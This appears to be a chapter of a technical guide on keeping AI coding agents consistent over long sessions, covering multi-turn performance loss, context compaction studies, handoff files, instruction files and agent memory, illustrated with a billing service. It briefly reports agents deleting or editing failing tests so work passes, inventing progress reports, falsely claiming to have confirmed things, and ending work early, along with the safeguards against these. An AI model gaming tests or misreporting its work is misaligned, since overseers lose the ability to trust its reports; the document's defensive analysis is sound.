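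The programs were a single function each, and people searched them in the same sitting. An agent that edits many files gives its user even less to do than a chatbot. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game. Half had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write the code themselves. The agent's users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about their own code. When they then had to add features without the agent, they did little better than the chatbot group, because their poorer understanding of the code roughly offset the advantage of starting with better code.

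People who accepted the agent's changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let changes through by sending the next request. But these groups had only seven and six people, and the file-by-file reviewers knew more about web programming at the start. They still scored lower than the average chatbot user.

Neither experiment followed people for weeks or months, so how fast such knowledge fades in a real project is still unknown. In interviews reported in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), developers described accepting working code before they could explain it, which the researchers call comprehension debt. Some then left the repairs to the agent too and relied on tests to check them. That is reasonable as long as the tests cover what matters, but someone has to know the billing rules well enough to judge whether they do.

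People can keep some of that knowledge by doing a small part of the work themselves. Before approving a change to the late fee, the product manager could calculate the fee on one overdue invoice by hand and compare it with the program's result. If the two differ, either the code is wrong or she has misunderstood the rule, and she finds out before any customer receives the invoice.

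## Working through a long conversation

A developer who keeps one session open all day may send the agent forty requests. By the last one, the agent may no longer follow a requirement from the morning that still applies. Sometimes this happens because the harness shortens a conversation that no longer fits in the context window. But models also do worse in conversations that fit easily in the window.

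### Requirements that arrive one at a time

Suppose the product manager asks for a screen to refund late fees. In later messages she adds that refunds above €100 need her approval, that disputed invoices don't qualify, and that the refund has to appear on the next invoice.

Giving requirements in pieces like this caused the 39% average drop in scores that Breunig uses to illustrate context clash. The figure comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, in which Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 instructions for programming, database queries, summaries and three other kinds of task into pieces. Another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. When the 15 tested models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording the instructions did little harm and most of the damage came from spreading them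 over several messages.

The models mainly became less reliable. Their best runs scored about 16% lower, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The same series of messages can produce a good refund screen in one session and a poor one in the next. Besides building on premature answers, the models gave too much weight to the first and last messages, so they are especially likely to overlook the rule about disputed invoices.

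Repeating the requirements helps. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% with complete instructions and 59.1% with instructions in pieces. Repeating all earlier pieces in every message raised the score to 65.3%, and restating everything in a final message raised it to 76.6%. That is still well below the 90.9% for a list in a single message, probably because the earlier attempts were still in the context. Laban and Hayashi call the final restatement unrealistic because software can't tell which message will be the last. The product manager often can, so she could send the full list before the agent starts building.

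Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They blame a gap between what users mean and what models understand, rather than a lack of capability, and report that their method significantly reduces the loss in a range of models. The two accounts are partly compatible, since the original experiment also found only a modest loss in the models' best performance.

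The strongest models in that experiment, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now more than a year old, so the 39% is a poor estimate for current ones. A team can test its own model by giving it ten requirements in one message, then the same ten in separate messages in a new session. Each version needs several runs, because an unreliable model can do well once by luck.

### Errors that lead to more errors

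Even a low, constant error rate limits how long a model can work without a mistake. If each step succeeds with probability p and the model never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If every step is 99% accurate, a run of about 69 steps has an even chance of being free of errors. At 99.9% accuracy, the run can be about 693 steps long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from this calculation and then shows that real error rates rise as the work goes on.

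In one test, a model has a list of words, each with a number. Every message names one word, and the model adds its number to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best of the first group tested, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in over half its runs by step 15.

The researchers separated the effect of errors from the effect of length by replacing the model's earlier answers with ones that had a chosen error rate. The largest models were nearly perfect at step 100 when the history was fully correct, but they made more mistakes when a history of the same length contained more errors. Models learn to continue text in likely ways, and after many wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely.

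Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This suggests it is a smaller problem for current reasoning models, although the researchers ran this comparison only on the Qwen3 family. Reasoning didn't help when requirements arrived in pieces: o3 and DeepSeek-R1 declined about as much as the other models. It also doesn't remove errors already in the files, such as the wrong late fee.

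In the running-total test, asking models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem. Removing the earlier answers from the context reduced it, so shortening a conversation can help even when the context window is far from full.

### How compaction works

A turn in which the agent opens ten files of 400 lines adds about 40,000 tokens, so 25 such turns fill a million-token window. Most harnesses respond with compaction. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, describe a typical procedure, here with the settings for one of their models:

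1. The harness watches the length of the context. When fewer than 10,240 of the 64,000 available tokens are left, it starts compaction.
2. It asks the model to summarise the goal, the completed actions, important observations, unresolved errors, the current state and likely next steps.
3. It builds a new context from the standing instructions, the summary and the last two steps. Each step is a response from the model with the tool result that followed, and the harness copies both exactly.
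4. The agent continues until the context fills up again.

At the next compaction, the model summarises the current context, including the previous summary. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) describes the same cycle, but with the original task kept word for word, which protects the first request. In a long conversation, though, people set many of the limits later, and after the second compaction the agent has them only in a summary of a summary.

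If each compaction has a 90% chance of keeping a given instruction in the summary, the instruction has a 59% chance of surviving five compactions (0.9⁵). In practice, the chances aren't independent, and some instructions are much easier to lose than others.

### How one instruction disappears

Suppose the product manager changes the billing service's rounding rule at turn 4. The auditors have already approved last year's invoices, so the new rule must not affect those invoices.

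| Point in the session | What the context contains about the rule |
|---|---|
| Turn 4 | "Use the new rounding rule from 1 January. Never recalculate older invoices, because the auditors have approved them." |
| First compaction, after turn 15 | "New rounding rule finished for invoices from 1 January. Older invoices unchanged." |
| Second compaction, after turn 31 | "Rounding rule finished and tested. Refund screen in progress." |

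The first summary records a prohibition as finished work and omits the reason for it. Sixteen turns about refunds follow, and the second summary shortens that record to a few words. At turn 33 the developer asks the agent to make rounding consistent in all reports. The agent finds a condition in the code that exempts older invoices, assumes it is an oversight and removes it. The reports now show totals that differ from those the auditors approved.

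The example is invented, but real summaries fail in similar ways. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another. The summary's instruction was to remove the function everywhere, and the program broke. Such distortions were less common than omissions, which accounted for about 90% of the failures the paper examines.

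Compaction seems especially likely to drop prohibitions. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) cites research in which compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what not to do, far more often than specifications of what to build.

### Summaries, dropped steps and cleared results

A harness can also shorten a conversation without writing a summary.

| Method | What stays in the context | What the agent loses |
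|---|---|---|
| Summary | A short account of the whole conversation and the last few steps | Exact wording, and anything the model thought unimportant |
| Dropping the oldest steps | The most recent steps, unchanged | Everything before them, apart from any text the harness protects |
| Clearing tool results | The messages and tool calls | File contents and command output, until it fetches them again |

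In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared summarizing an agent's conversation with dropping its old steps. They tested MiniMax-M3 on 147 tasks from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that agents operate through commands. Dropping old steps worked as well as summarizing or slightly better until the tightest limit on context length, where the model solved 42.2% of tasks with old steps dropped and 72.8% with summaries. Both methods did worse than keeping the full conversation.

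The agents in the AppWorld test could look up lost facts again because the apps still held them. An agent working on the billing code can likewise reopen a file. But it can't recover the auditors' restriction from the code, so the test doesn't show that dropping a product manager's messages is safe.

Summaries also disrupted work in progress. The researchers restored the agent to the same state at 590 compaction points and let it continue with and without the new summary. With the summary, the app rejected about 11 more actions with an error per 100 first steps, and the agent repeated more of its earlier actions over the next few steps. At the tightest limit, agents with a summary often failed to recognise that they had finished. When a task should have ended, they ended it in 44.6% of samples, compared with 77.2% for agents whose old steps were dropped and 66.6% for agents with the full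 history.

Results also became less repeatable with compaction. On another set of 168 tasks, MiniMax-M3 with the full history solved 94.0% at least once in two runs and 77.4% both times. With a 4,096-token limit and a common summary prompt, those figures fell to 83.3% and 59.5%. One successful run with compaction is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than one without it.

The better method also depended on the model. On those 168 tasks, the same summary prompt scored 71.4% with MiniMax-M3, compared with 63.7% for dropping old steps. With Kimi K2.7 Code, the summary prompt scored 46.1% and dropping old steps scored 58.3%.

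### Keeping recent text exact and letting the past go

*CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho et al., 2026) argues that a mostly correct summary can be worse than an obvious gap, because when the summary looks complete, the agent doesn't reopen the files and keeps working from the summary's errors.

Their method shortens the history by deleting text, never by rewriting it. It keeps the standing instructions, the first request and the latest steps in full. From older steps it drops every tool result longer than 500 characters, cuts the agent's reasoning to 300 characters, and reduces each tool call to its name and main arguments so that the agent can repeat it. At the next compaction it discards the previous shortened history and shortens only what came after it. The agent therefore sees accurate excerpts from the recent past and almost nothing from before. Older work can still influence the agent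 indirectly, because the agent could see it when it wrote the text that remains.

The researchers compared the methods with Kimi K2.7 on real bug reports and on much longer tasks in which an agent repeatedly speeds up programs for graphics processors.

| Method | Bug reports solved | Cost per report | Speed-up of graphics programs | Cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the oldest steps | 72.8% | $0.26 | 2.86× | $21.52 |
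| Summary | 70.3% | $0.18 | 3.47× | $8.10 |
| Clearing tool results, with summaries when needed | 71.0% | $0.20 | 3.33× | $12.84 |
| CliffCompaction | 71.3% | $0.19 | 3.58× | $8.32 |

The methods differ too little on bug reports to be ranked, but their costs on the long tasks differ greatly. Dropping old steps keeps changing the beginning of the prompt, which loses the discount on repeated text.

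In a test of command-line tasks, Kimi K2.6 solved 61.4% using CliffCompaction with a 16,000-token limit, compared with 55.5% using summaries at the same limit and 59.2% using the full context. CliffCompaction also cost less than half as much as the full context. With an 8,000-token limit, the model solved 50.0% using CliffCompaction and 43.0% using summaries.

In these benchmarks, the first message contains the whole task, and CliffCompaction always keeps that message. The benchmarks therefore don't measure what happens to an instruction given later, such as in turn 4. CliffCompaction would have discarded the message about the auditors by the second compaction, so the billing team would have to store it somewhere else.

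### Telling the agent what is missing

Woolford and Suzuki studied one decision that an agent lost through compaction. The agent was writing an extension for Pi, a coding harness, to remove stray line breaks from text that users copied. In its reasoning, it worked out how to intercept Pi's copy function and decided to do so. Compaction happened before it had written any of the extension. Afterwards, the agent told the user that intercepting the function was impossible and built a workaround.

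The researchers restarted the session many times from the moment before compaction, changing only the compaction method. Their own method, TC, keeps all user messages and visible agent messages word for word and in order. It shortens tool calls and removes tool results and reasoning, so it resembles clearing tool results. TC also gives the agent guidance on what is missing and how to search the full history, and a warning that earlier claims aren't verified facts.

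| Compaction method | Runs that kept the original plan |
|---|---|
| None | 15 of 15 |
| TC | 24 of 35 |
| TC without the guidance | 20 of 35 |
| TC without access to earlier reasoning | 40 of 70 |
| Pi's default summary | 13 of 35 |
| pi-vcc, which keeps a shorter extract | 12 of 35 |

The difference between TC with and without guidance could be due to chance (p = 0.18), but the guidance changed what agents searched for. With it, 8 of 37 searches were for earlier designs or decisions. Six of those returned the original plan, and five of the six runs kept to it. Without it, none of the 37 searches were for a design or decision.

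Pi's summaries were often misleading as well as incomplete. Of the 35 summaries, 26 stated flatly that an extension couldn't intercept the copy function, although the agent had already worked out how to do it. Some agents then treated this as their own finding. One wrote "I confirmed earlier" about a claim it had only read in the summary.

The exact record of the agent's messages seems to matter more than the guidance. TC beat the other methods even when the agent couldn't recover its earlier reasoning, probably because the agent's visible messages still showed where the work was heading. With GPT-6.1 Terra, the same version of TC kept the plan in 14 of 20 runs, while Pi's default summary kept it in none of 20.

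All of this evidence comes from one session, which the researchers chose because compaction had derailed it, and one of the methods is their own. But they registered their hypotheses in advance and had models score the results without being shown which method produced them. Adding a short notice after compaction takes little enough effort that this evidence is sufficient to justify it. The notice could tell the agent that the harness has removed earlier messages, that it should check the summary's claims against the files, and that it can search the full history for decisions and reasons.

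### Training and checking summaries

The quality of the summaries can make a large difference to how well an agent performs. Li and colleagues kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the coding agent and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. The agent solved between 49.0% and 55.5% of bug reports, depending on the summary model.

Researchers have tried several ways to improve summaries. CompactionRL uses reinforcement learning on whole tasks, so a summary earns the same reward as the actions around it. If the final code passes the tests, the model becomes more likely to write summaries like the ones it used.

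In *AutoCompact*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also trained the model to decide when to compact. While they collected examples, a stronger model checked whether the agent had compacted at a good moment, whether its summary was complete and whether its next actions followed from that summary. The stronger model corrected mistakes before the agent continued. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on task success.

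RECAP gives each summary a more direct score by measuring how much it changes what the model does next. For every token the agent writes after compaction, the researchers compare the model's probabilities under the two contexts:

D = Σ KL( p(token | compacted context) ‖ p(token | original context) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The training reward is task success minus a multiple of D. Training also teaches the model to act on the summary as it would have acted on the full history.

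Slipstream requires no training. The agent keeps working from the original context while a second process summarizes it, so the agent's next few steps show which facts and plans it needed. A judge model checks the summary against those steps and has it corrected if something is missing. Summarizing in parallel also reduced total running time by 11% to 40%. Without the check, parallel work alone left accuracy close to that of ordinary compaction, so the accuracy gain comes from the check.

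Min and colleagues use a similar signal to improve the prompt for summaries. Their system, TRACE, rewrites the prompt to favor summaries that lead to fewer blocked or repeated actions.

| System | What it optimises | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompactionRL | Task success | The same models with untrained compaction | 5.5 and 6.6 points on bug reports |
| AutoCompact | Timing, summary and next actions, then task success | The same model with its full history | 9.2 points on bug reports |
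| RECAP | Task success and unchanged behaviour | Training on task success alone | 4.3 points on bug reports |
| Slipstream | Agreement with the agent's next steps | Unchecked summaries | 2.6 to 8.8 points on bug reports |
| TRACE | Fewer blocked and repeated actions | The best existing summary prompt | 5.7 points on AppWorld |

The systems can't be ranked by these gains, because the models and comparisons differ. AutoCompact's gain also comes partly from reinforcement learning making the model better at coding. Compaction contributed too, since the same trained model solved fewer tasks when the researchers ignored its compaction calls. TRACE and Slipstream are the most practical for a team that uses a commercial model, because neither changes the model itself.

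None of these systems was built to preserve an instruction that becomes relevant several requests later. The training rewards cover a single task, and Slipstream's judge receives an average of 3.7 further steps in coding work. After the second compaction in the billing example, those steps would be about the refund screen, so the judge would accept a summary that omits the auditors' restriction.

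### When to compact and what to keep word for word

Compaction is better done at the end of a piece of work than in the middle. AutoCompact learns to wait until the agent has settled a question, such as the cause of a bug, and no longer needs the details of the search. In the Pi session, compaction came after the agent had made its decision but before it had written any of the code. If compaction can't wait, the developer can first ask the agent to state its plan and reasons in a visible message, because many harnesses discard the agent's reasoning.

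The best threshold for compacting is less clear. According to Chen and colleagues, Anthropic recommends compacting at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work and 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex tasks. In their own tests, Chen and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the threshold and accuracy, though CliffCompaction did clearly worse at 8,000 tokens than at 16,000. For the billing service, a sensible starting point is to compact between requests, well before the window is full, and leave enough room for the files the next request needs.

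The harness should keep people's messages word for word, because they take up little space. Forty requests of 60 words each come to about 3,200 tokens, less than 2% of a 200,000-token window. Tool calls and their results made up 84% of the context in one breakdown by Nguyen and colleagues. The harness can remove most of that, since the agent can reopen files and rerun many commands. It should also keep the agent's stated decisions, the latest steps, and exact amounts, dates and file names.

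Newer requests can contradict older ones, so the copies have to stay in order, with a note when a later message replaces an earlier one. After compaction, the developer can ask the agent to list the restrictions that still apply, then compare the list with the original messages. If the line about the auditors is missing, she can restore it before the agent changes any invoices.

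## Passing the work from one session to the next

When the developer ends a session, the next one starts without even a summary of the conversation. The agent can work out what the billing service does by reading its code, specification and handbook, but it usually can't work out why the service does it.

For example, the condition that protects the audited invoices from the new rounding rule looks the same in the code whether someone added it on purpose or forgot to remove it. Leth, whose banned word came back weeks after he removed it, lists other things that code doesn't show: options that looked better on paper but he rejected, approaches he tried and abandoned, and constraints that exist only because of something a user once did. An agent without this information may suggest a rejected option again, with good arguments for it.

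Leth now has his agent write a journal entry after every session. It covers the decisions, the alternatives, what broke and what is still open. Each postponed item keeps the date it was first flagged, so if it's still there months later, he can see that the reason for postponing it has probably expired. The agent writes the entries because Leth would skip them after long, difficult sessions, which are the ones most worth recording. At the start of a new session, the agent reads a short summary of recent weeks and opens a daily entry only if it needs the detail.

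### One set-up session, then one feature at a time

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described a more structured method. Anthropic had tried to get agents to build a copy of claude.ai, its chat website, over many sessions. Even with compaction, the agents failed in two ways. Some tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so the next session had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, a new session would see that some features worked and declare the job finished.

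Anthropic's solution starts with a special set-up session. The agent writes a script called `init.sh` to start the app, a progress file, and a list of every feature the finished app needs. It then makes a first Git commit. For the claude.ai copy, the list had over 200 features. An entry for the billing service's refund screen might look like this:

```json
{
  "description": "Refunds above €100 need the product manager's approval",
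  "steps": [
    "Request a refund of €150 on a paid late fee",
    "Check that the refund is waiting for approval",
    "Approve it as the product manager",
    "Check that it appears on the customer's next invoice"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

Every feature starts with `passes` set to false. In each later session, the agent builds one feature, tests it, updates the progress file and commits the result. It has to leave the code tidy enough for someone else to start on the next feature straight away.

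A guide by the training company JR Academy lists two more failures that such a harness should prevent. A feature can pass its unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and still not work for a user. A session can also build on a program that was already broken, so the new code hides the old fault.

| Failure | What prevents it |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to build everything and runs out of context | One feature per session |
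| The next session has to guess what happened | The progress file and the Git history |
| The agent declares the project finished too early | A list in which every feature starts as failing |
| A feature passes its unit tests but doesn't work for a user | Test steps that the agent carries out in the running app |
| New code hides an existing fault | A basic test at the start of every session |

The list only works if agents can't weaken it. Anthropic's prompt includes the warning that "it is unacceptable to remove or edit tests". *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes this as a guard against deleting failing tests to make a project pass. The harness can enforce the rule more reliably. Because the list is in JSON, a structured data format, a short program can reject any edit that changes more than the `passes` field.

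Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers the company's current models, recommends that an agent start each session by confirming which folder it is in, reading the progress notes, test list and Git log, and running a basic test of the whole program before adding anything. Anthropic gave the same advice in its 2025 guide for Claude Sonnet 4.5, several model generations earlier.

According to Osmani, a team can take an evening to build a simple system for passing work from one session to the next. In the "Ralph loop", a script picks the next unfinished task, calls the agent with an empty context, runs the tests, records the result and starts again.

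Anthropic developed its method for new apps that agents build on their own. In the billing service, the developer and product manager also edit files between sessions, so the notes can be out of date by the next morning.

### Starting fresh or compacting

A harness can also start a new session in the middle of a job instead of compacting the context. In a later post, covered by InfoQ (2026) in April, Anthropic explains why this worked better for Claude Sonnet 4.5. As the context filled up, the model began to finish its work too early, apparently because it was close to what it treated as its limit, a behaviour Anthropic calls "context anxiety". This continued even after compaction shortened the conversation, but stopped when the harness cleared the context completely and gave a new agent a handoff file.

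A fresh start makes the harness more complicated, uses extra tokens and takes time. The larger risk is that the handoff file leaves something out. But a fresh start removes every outdated copy of a file from the context.

The advantage of fresh starts depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly no longer ended its work early, so Anthropic dropped the fresh starts and ran the whole build as one session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the old resets "dead weight". But Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that this newer model still occasionally suggests a new session or cuts its work short in very long sessions, most often when the harness shows it a countdown of remaining tokens.

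The harness for Opus 4.5 split the work into sprints of one feature each, and a second agent tested the app after every sprint. Opus 4.6 made the sprints unnecessary too, and Anthropic removed them and moved the testing to the end. The agent that wrote the code then worked coherently for over two hours on a music-editing program. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124.

The planning agent stayed because, without it to expand the request into a specification, the coding agent built a smaller app. The testing agent stayed because it still found features that only appeared to work, such as a record button that switched on and off without recording sound. A feature list based on the coding agent's own reports would have shown that button as done.

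These are Anthropic's experiences with its own harness, and the company gives no scores comparing fresh starts with compaction. For the billing service, a sensible rule is to start a new session between unrelated requests and use compaction only when a single request outgrows the context. Either way, the harness should keep the full log of each session outside the context, so that a later session can look up any decision the handoff file omits. Anthropic's hosted agents keep their logs this way.

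### A handoff file for the billing service

Here is a handoff file that an agent might write at the end of a session on refunds.

```
HANDOFF, 2 December 2026, after commit 4f2a91c

DONE
- Refund form and approval step.

NEW DECISIONS (also in decisions.md)
- D14: Never recalculate invoices from before 1 January 2026.
  Why: the auditors have approved them.
  Rejected: one rounding rule for all invoices. It would
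  simplify the code but change approved totals.
  Decided by: product manager.
- D15: Never call refunds "instant" in the handbook.
  Why: some banks take three days.
  Rejected: "instant in most cases".
  Decided by: product manager.

OPEN
- The next task is to show the refund on the following invoice, starting in refunds.py.
- The German reminder emails have been postponed since 24 November while we wait for the translator. We will look at them again on 15 January.
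- We have not checked whether handbook page 31 still assumes a 30-day term.

CHECK BEFORE STARTING
- git status --short               expect no output
- git diff --stat 4f2a91c          expect only HANDOFF.md and decisions.md
- pytest tests/billing             expect 212 passed
- grep -rniw "instant" handbook/   expect no output
```

The next session can see from the reason for D14 that the exemption is deliberate and when the decision might expire, for example if the auditors reopen last year's accounts. Listing the rejected option saves the team from arguing about it again. The agent should also put "D14" in a comment beside the exemption, because a later session may open the code without reading the decisions.

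The "Open" part separates work the team has postponed from work nobody has checked. Without this distinction, page 31 could be mistaken for a finished page in a new session.

With these commands, the next session doesn't have to rely on the agent's own report. Anthropic found that telling Fable 5 to compare each progress claim with a tool result nearly eliminated invented status reports, even in tasks designed to provoke them. Running the checks at the start of the next session also catches anything that changed overnight. The second command lists changes to existing files since the agent's last commit, including the developer's uncommitted edits.

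The last command turns the ban on the word into an invariant that a program can check. The team can also have the harness run the command after every edit, which would have caught Leth's word on the day it returned. D14 needs a test that recalculates an old invoice and compares it with the approved total. Decisions that no program can check depend on the agent reading the notes.

### Whether standing instruction files help

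Rules that apply to every session usually go in a standing instruction file. Most harnesses load this file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, into the context automatically. More than 60,000 open-source projects have one.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), the largest of three comparisons from that year, found no significant effect of instruction files on how many tasks agents solved. It tested four combinations of agent and model on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from lesser-known projects whose developers had written their own instruction files. The table compares each kind of file with having no file.

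| Instruction file | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a model, popular projects | −0.5% (p = 0.87) | +20% |
| Written by a model, lesser-known projects | −2% (p = 0.37) | +23% |
| Written by the developers, lesser-known projects | +2.4% (p = 0.21) | Up to +19% |

The developers' files did significantly better than the models' files (p = 0.038), but neither kind differed significantly from having no file.

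The agents hadn't ignored the instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used uv an average of 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. Project overviews, which many guides recommend, didn't help agents reach the right files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only requirements that the project's other documentation doesn't cover.

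Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result with Claude Code and Codex. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of attempts without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex succeeded in 58.8% without and 56.9% with. With only 15 to 17 tasks per agent, the experiment had a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference, so it adds little to the larger study's evidence on success rates.

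Khatri's account of the failures is more useful. In the attempts that came closest to succeeding, the agents mostly made design or programming mistakes that no information about the project would have prevented. For example, one agent built a complete compiler optimisation that contained a bug.

The studies disagree about whether instruction files make agents more efficient. Khatri cites work by Lulla and colleagues, who found that the files made agents faster and reduced their output, while Gloaguen and colleagues found that they added steps and cost. The content of the files may explain part of the difference, since a warning about a slow command can plausibly save time, while a general instruction to test thoroughly adds work. One project in Khatri's study had a file warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt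 instead of 3.7 and finished about 24% sooner. That comparison covers only five tasks, and Codex was no faster on them.

None of these results shows whether instruction files keep a project consistent over many sessions. Each task was a single change, and an agent passed if the code passed the tests. An agent could recalculate every approved invoice or call refunds "instant" and still pass, unless a test covered it. The most relevant finding for consistency is that agents usually follow the instructions in these files, which is a good reason to write down unusual rules and leave out anything the agent can find by looking at the project.

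### How instructions and specifications age

An instruction can become outdated when the project or the model changes. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) reported that the company had removed over 80% of Claude Code's standing prompt for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Many of the old rules were meant to prevent mistakes that earlier models made. Some also contradicted each other, so a single request might contain instructions both to leave suitable documentation and to add no comments. Anthropic now recommends a short CLAUDE.md that focuses on the project's unexpected features and points to other files for details.

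This doesn't mean that a team can delete 80% of its own instructions. Some instructions, such as "Don't add needless comments", correct a model's habit, and a better model may not need them. Others, such as "Never recalculate approved invoices", record a company decision that no model can work out from the code. When the team adopts a new model, it can remove the instructions that correct habits one at a time and check whether anything gets worse. It should keep those that record company decisions until someone at the company changes the decision.

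Specifications last longer if they describe results and leave the method open. Anthropic told its planning agent to avoid detailed technical design, because a mistake there would spread into everything built on it. Before each sprint, the coding and testing agents agreed on exact criteria for success. One sprint for a video game's level editor had 27 criteria. For the billing service, the specification should state that the late fee applies to the amount before tax, but it doesn't need to name the function that calculates the fee.

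Anthropic also suggests using a detailed set of tests as a specification. One advantage is that tests fail when the program stops matching them. But a test that checks the old rounding rule doesn't show why the rule exists, and an agent asked to unify the rounding might change the test as well. The test should therefore refer to D14.

### Notes that collapse when a model rewrites them

A progress file that grows with every session will eventually need shortening, but having the model rewrite it can make the agent less accurate. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that kept notes on how to operate the AppWorld apps and rewrote them in full after every task. After 60 steps, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the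 agent achieved with no notes at all.

The researchers' alternative stores the notes as separate items, each with an identifier and a count of how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. After a task, a model proposes a few new or corrected items. An ordinary program then adds them to the collection and removes items that mean nearly the same thing as others. Because no model rewrites the whole collection, one bad update can't erase it. Compared with other ways of improving a model's context, the method raised scores by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial tasks.

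The collapse shows that a rewrite can destroy sixty steps of notes at once, but one case, with one note-keeping method and a 2025 model, isn't enough to tell how often this happens. The billing team can avoid the risk with little effort by letting the agent replace the handoff file every session but only add to `decisions.md`. To change a decision, the agent adds a new entry that names the old one and gives the reason.

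Zhang and colleagues also argue that models work best with long, detailed notes, whereas Anthropic recommends short instruction files. The disagreement comes partly from differences in the tasks. An agent that repeatedly operates the same apps can reuse detailed tactics, while an agent fixing a typo in the handbook needs almost none of what the team knows about refunds. A large collection of notes can still leave the context short if the agent opens only the entries it needs. `decisions.md` could start with a one-line index so that an agent working on rounding can find D14 without reading the rest.

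### When the memory is wrong

Agents spend a lot of effort relearning the same things. In *Turning Coding Sessions Into Shared Agent Memory*, Dolezal (2026) examined 107 sessions in which Claude Code and Codex worked on the AI SDK, a software library from Vercel. The sessions produced 242 facts about the project, and 68 of them came up in more than one task. In 59 sessions, agents learned that they had to build certain packages before running the tests.

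The project's instruction file listed the build command but didn't explain the error message that appears when someone skips the build. An agent that saw the message still had to work out that the build had been skipped. A note that pairs the error message with its cause is therefore more useful than the command alone.

Dolezal works for Dosu, which sells shared memory for agents, so the company benefits if repeated learning looks like a serious problem. The counts show that agents learned the same facts repeatedly, but they don't measure how much time a saved note would have spared them. The article's criticism of Dosu's own product is more convincing because it goes against the company's interest. When Dolezal checked pages the company had saved from earlier sessions, some contained wrong file paths, and one made a claim its cited source didn't support.

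A wrong note, like a wrong summary after compaction, can do more damage than a missing one. If a note gives the path of an old copy of the late-fee code, the agent may edit that copy and report success. Osmani describes a subtler problem, in which an agent learns a shortcut from a few unusual cases and starts applying it everywhere. For example, after two customers receive refunds without approval because of a bank error, the agent might record that small refunds don't need approval.

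Many harnesses now write such notes automatically. Claude Code saves memories as it works, and Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and reorganises the agents' memory. The team can let dreaming update the memory directly or review the changes first. For a billing system, the review is worth the few minutes it takes, because one false rule about refunds can affect every later session.

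The memory needs the same care as the code and the handbook. Anthropic's instructions for Fable 5 are a good start: keep one lesson in each file, record why it mattered, correct an existing note instead of adding a second one, and delete notes that prove wrong. The team can also require every note to name its source, such as a commit, a test or a message from the product manager. A program can check that the cited files and commits still exist, and a reviewer can check whether the source supports the claim.

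When a note and the code conflict, the agent can't assume that either is right. If `decisions.md` requires approval for refunds above €100 but the code requires it only above €200, someone may have changed the rule without recording it, or an agent may have broken it. The Git history shows who made the change and which request led to it. If that doesn't settle the question, the agent should ask the product manager before editing either one.

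## Keeping a program easy to change as it grows

A program can do everything its users need and still get harder to change every month. Suppose the company behind the billing service starts selling abroad. It gives German customers a five-day grace period before late fees start, and a month later it gives French customers ten days and a lower rate. Each time, the agent opens the late-fee function and adds a case at the top:

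```python
def late_fee(invoice):
    if invoice.country == "FR":
        if invoice.days_overdue <= 10:
            return 0
        return round(invoice.subtotal * 0.005, 2)
    if invoice.country == "DE":
        if invoice.days_overdue <= 5:
            return 0
        return round(invoice.subtotal * LATE_FEE_RATE, 2)
    if invoice.days_overdue <= 0:
        return 0
    return round(invoice.subtotal * LATE_FEE_RATE, 2)
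```

The tests pass after both requests, but the function now does the same calculation in three places. The agent has also copied all three into the code that previews the fee in reminder emails and the code that refunds it. If the company changes how it rounds fees, the agent has to find nine lines instead of one.

Programmers call this technical debt, the extra work that a shortcut causes later. They reduce it by refactoring, which means changing the structure of code without changing what it does. An agent that has to deliver one feature has little reason to refactor, because adding another branch is the smallest change that works. The instructions that prevent over-editing also discourage refactoring.

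### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when agents keep building on their own earlier work. The benchmark has 36 programming problems, each with three to eight stages called checkpoints, 196 in total. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for a given text or pattern. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches based on code structure, automatic corrections and three more languages. An agent that assumed Python throughout its first version has a lot to rewrite at the second checkpoint.

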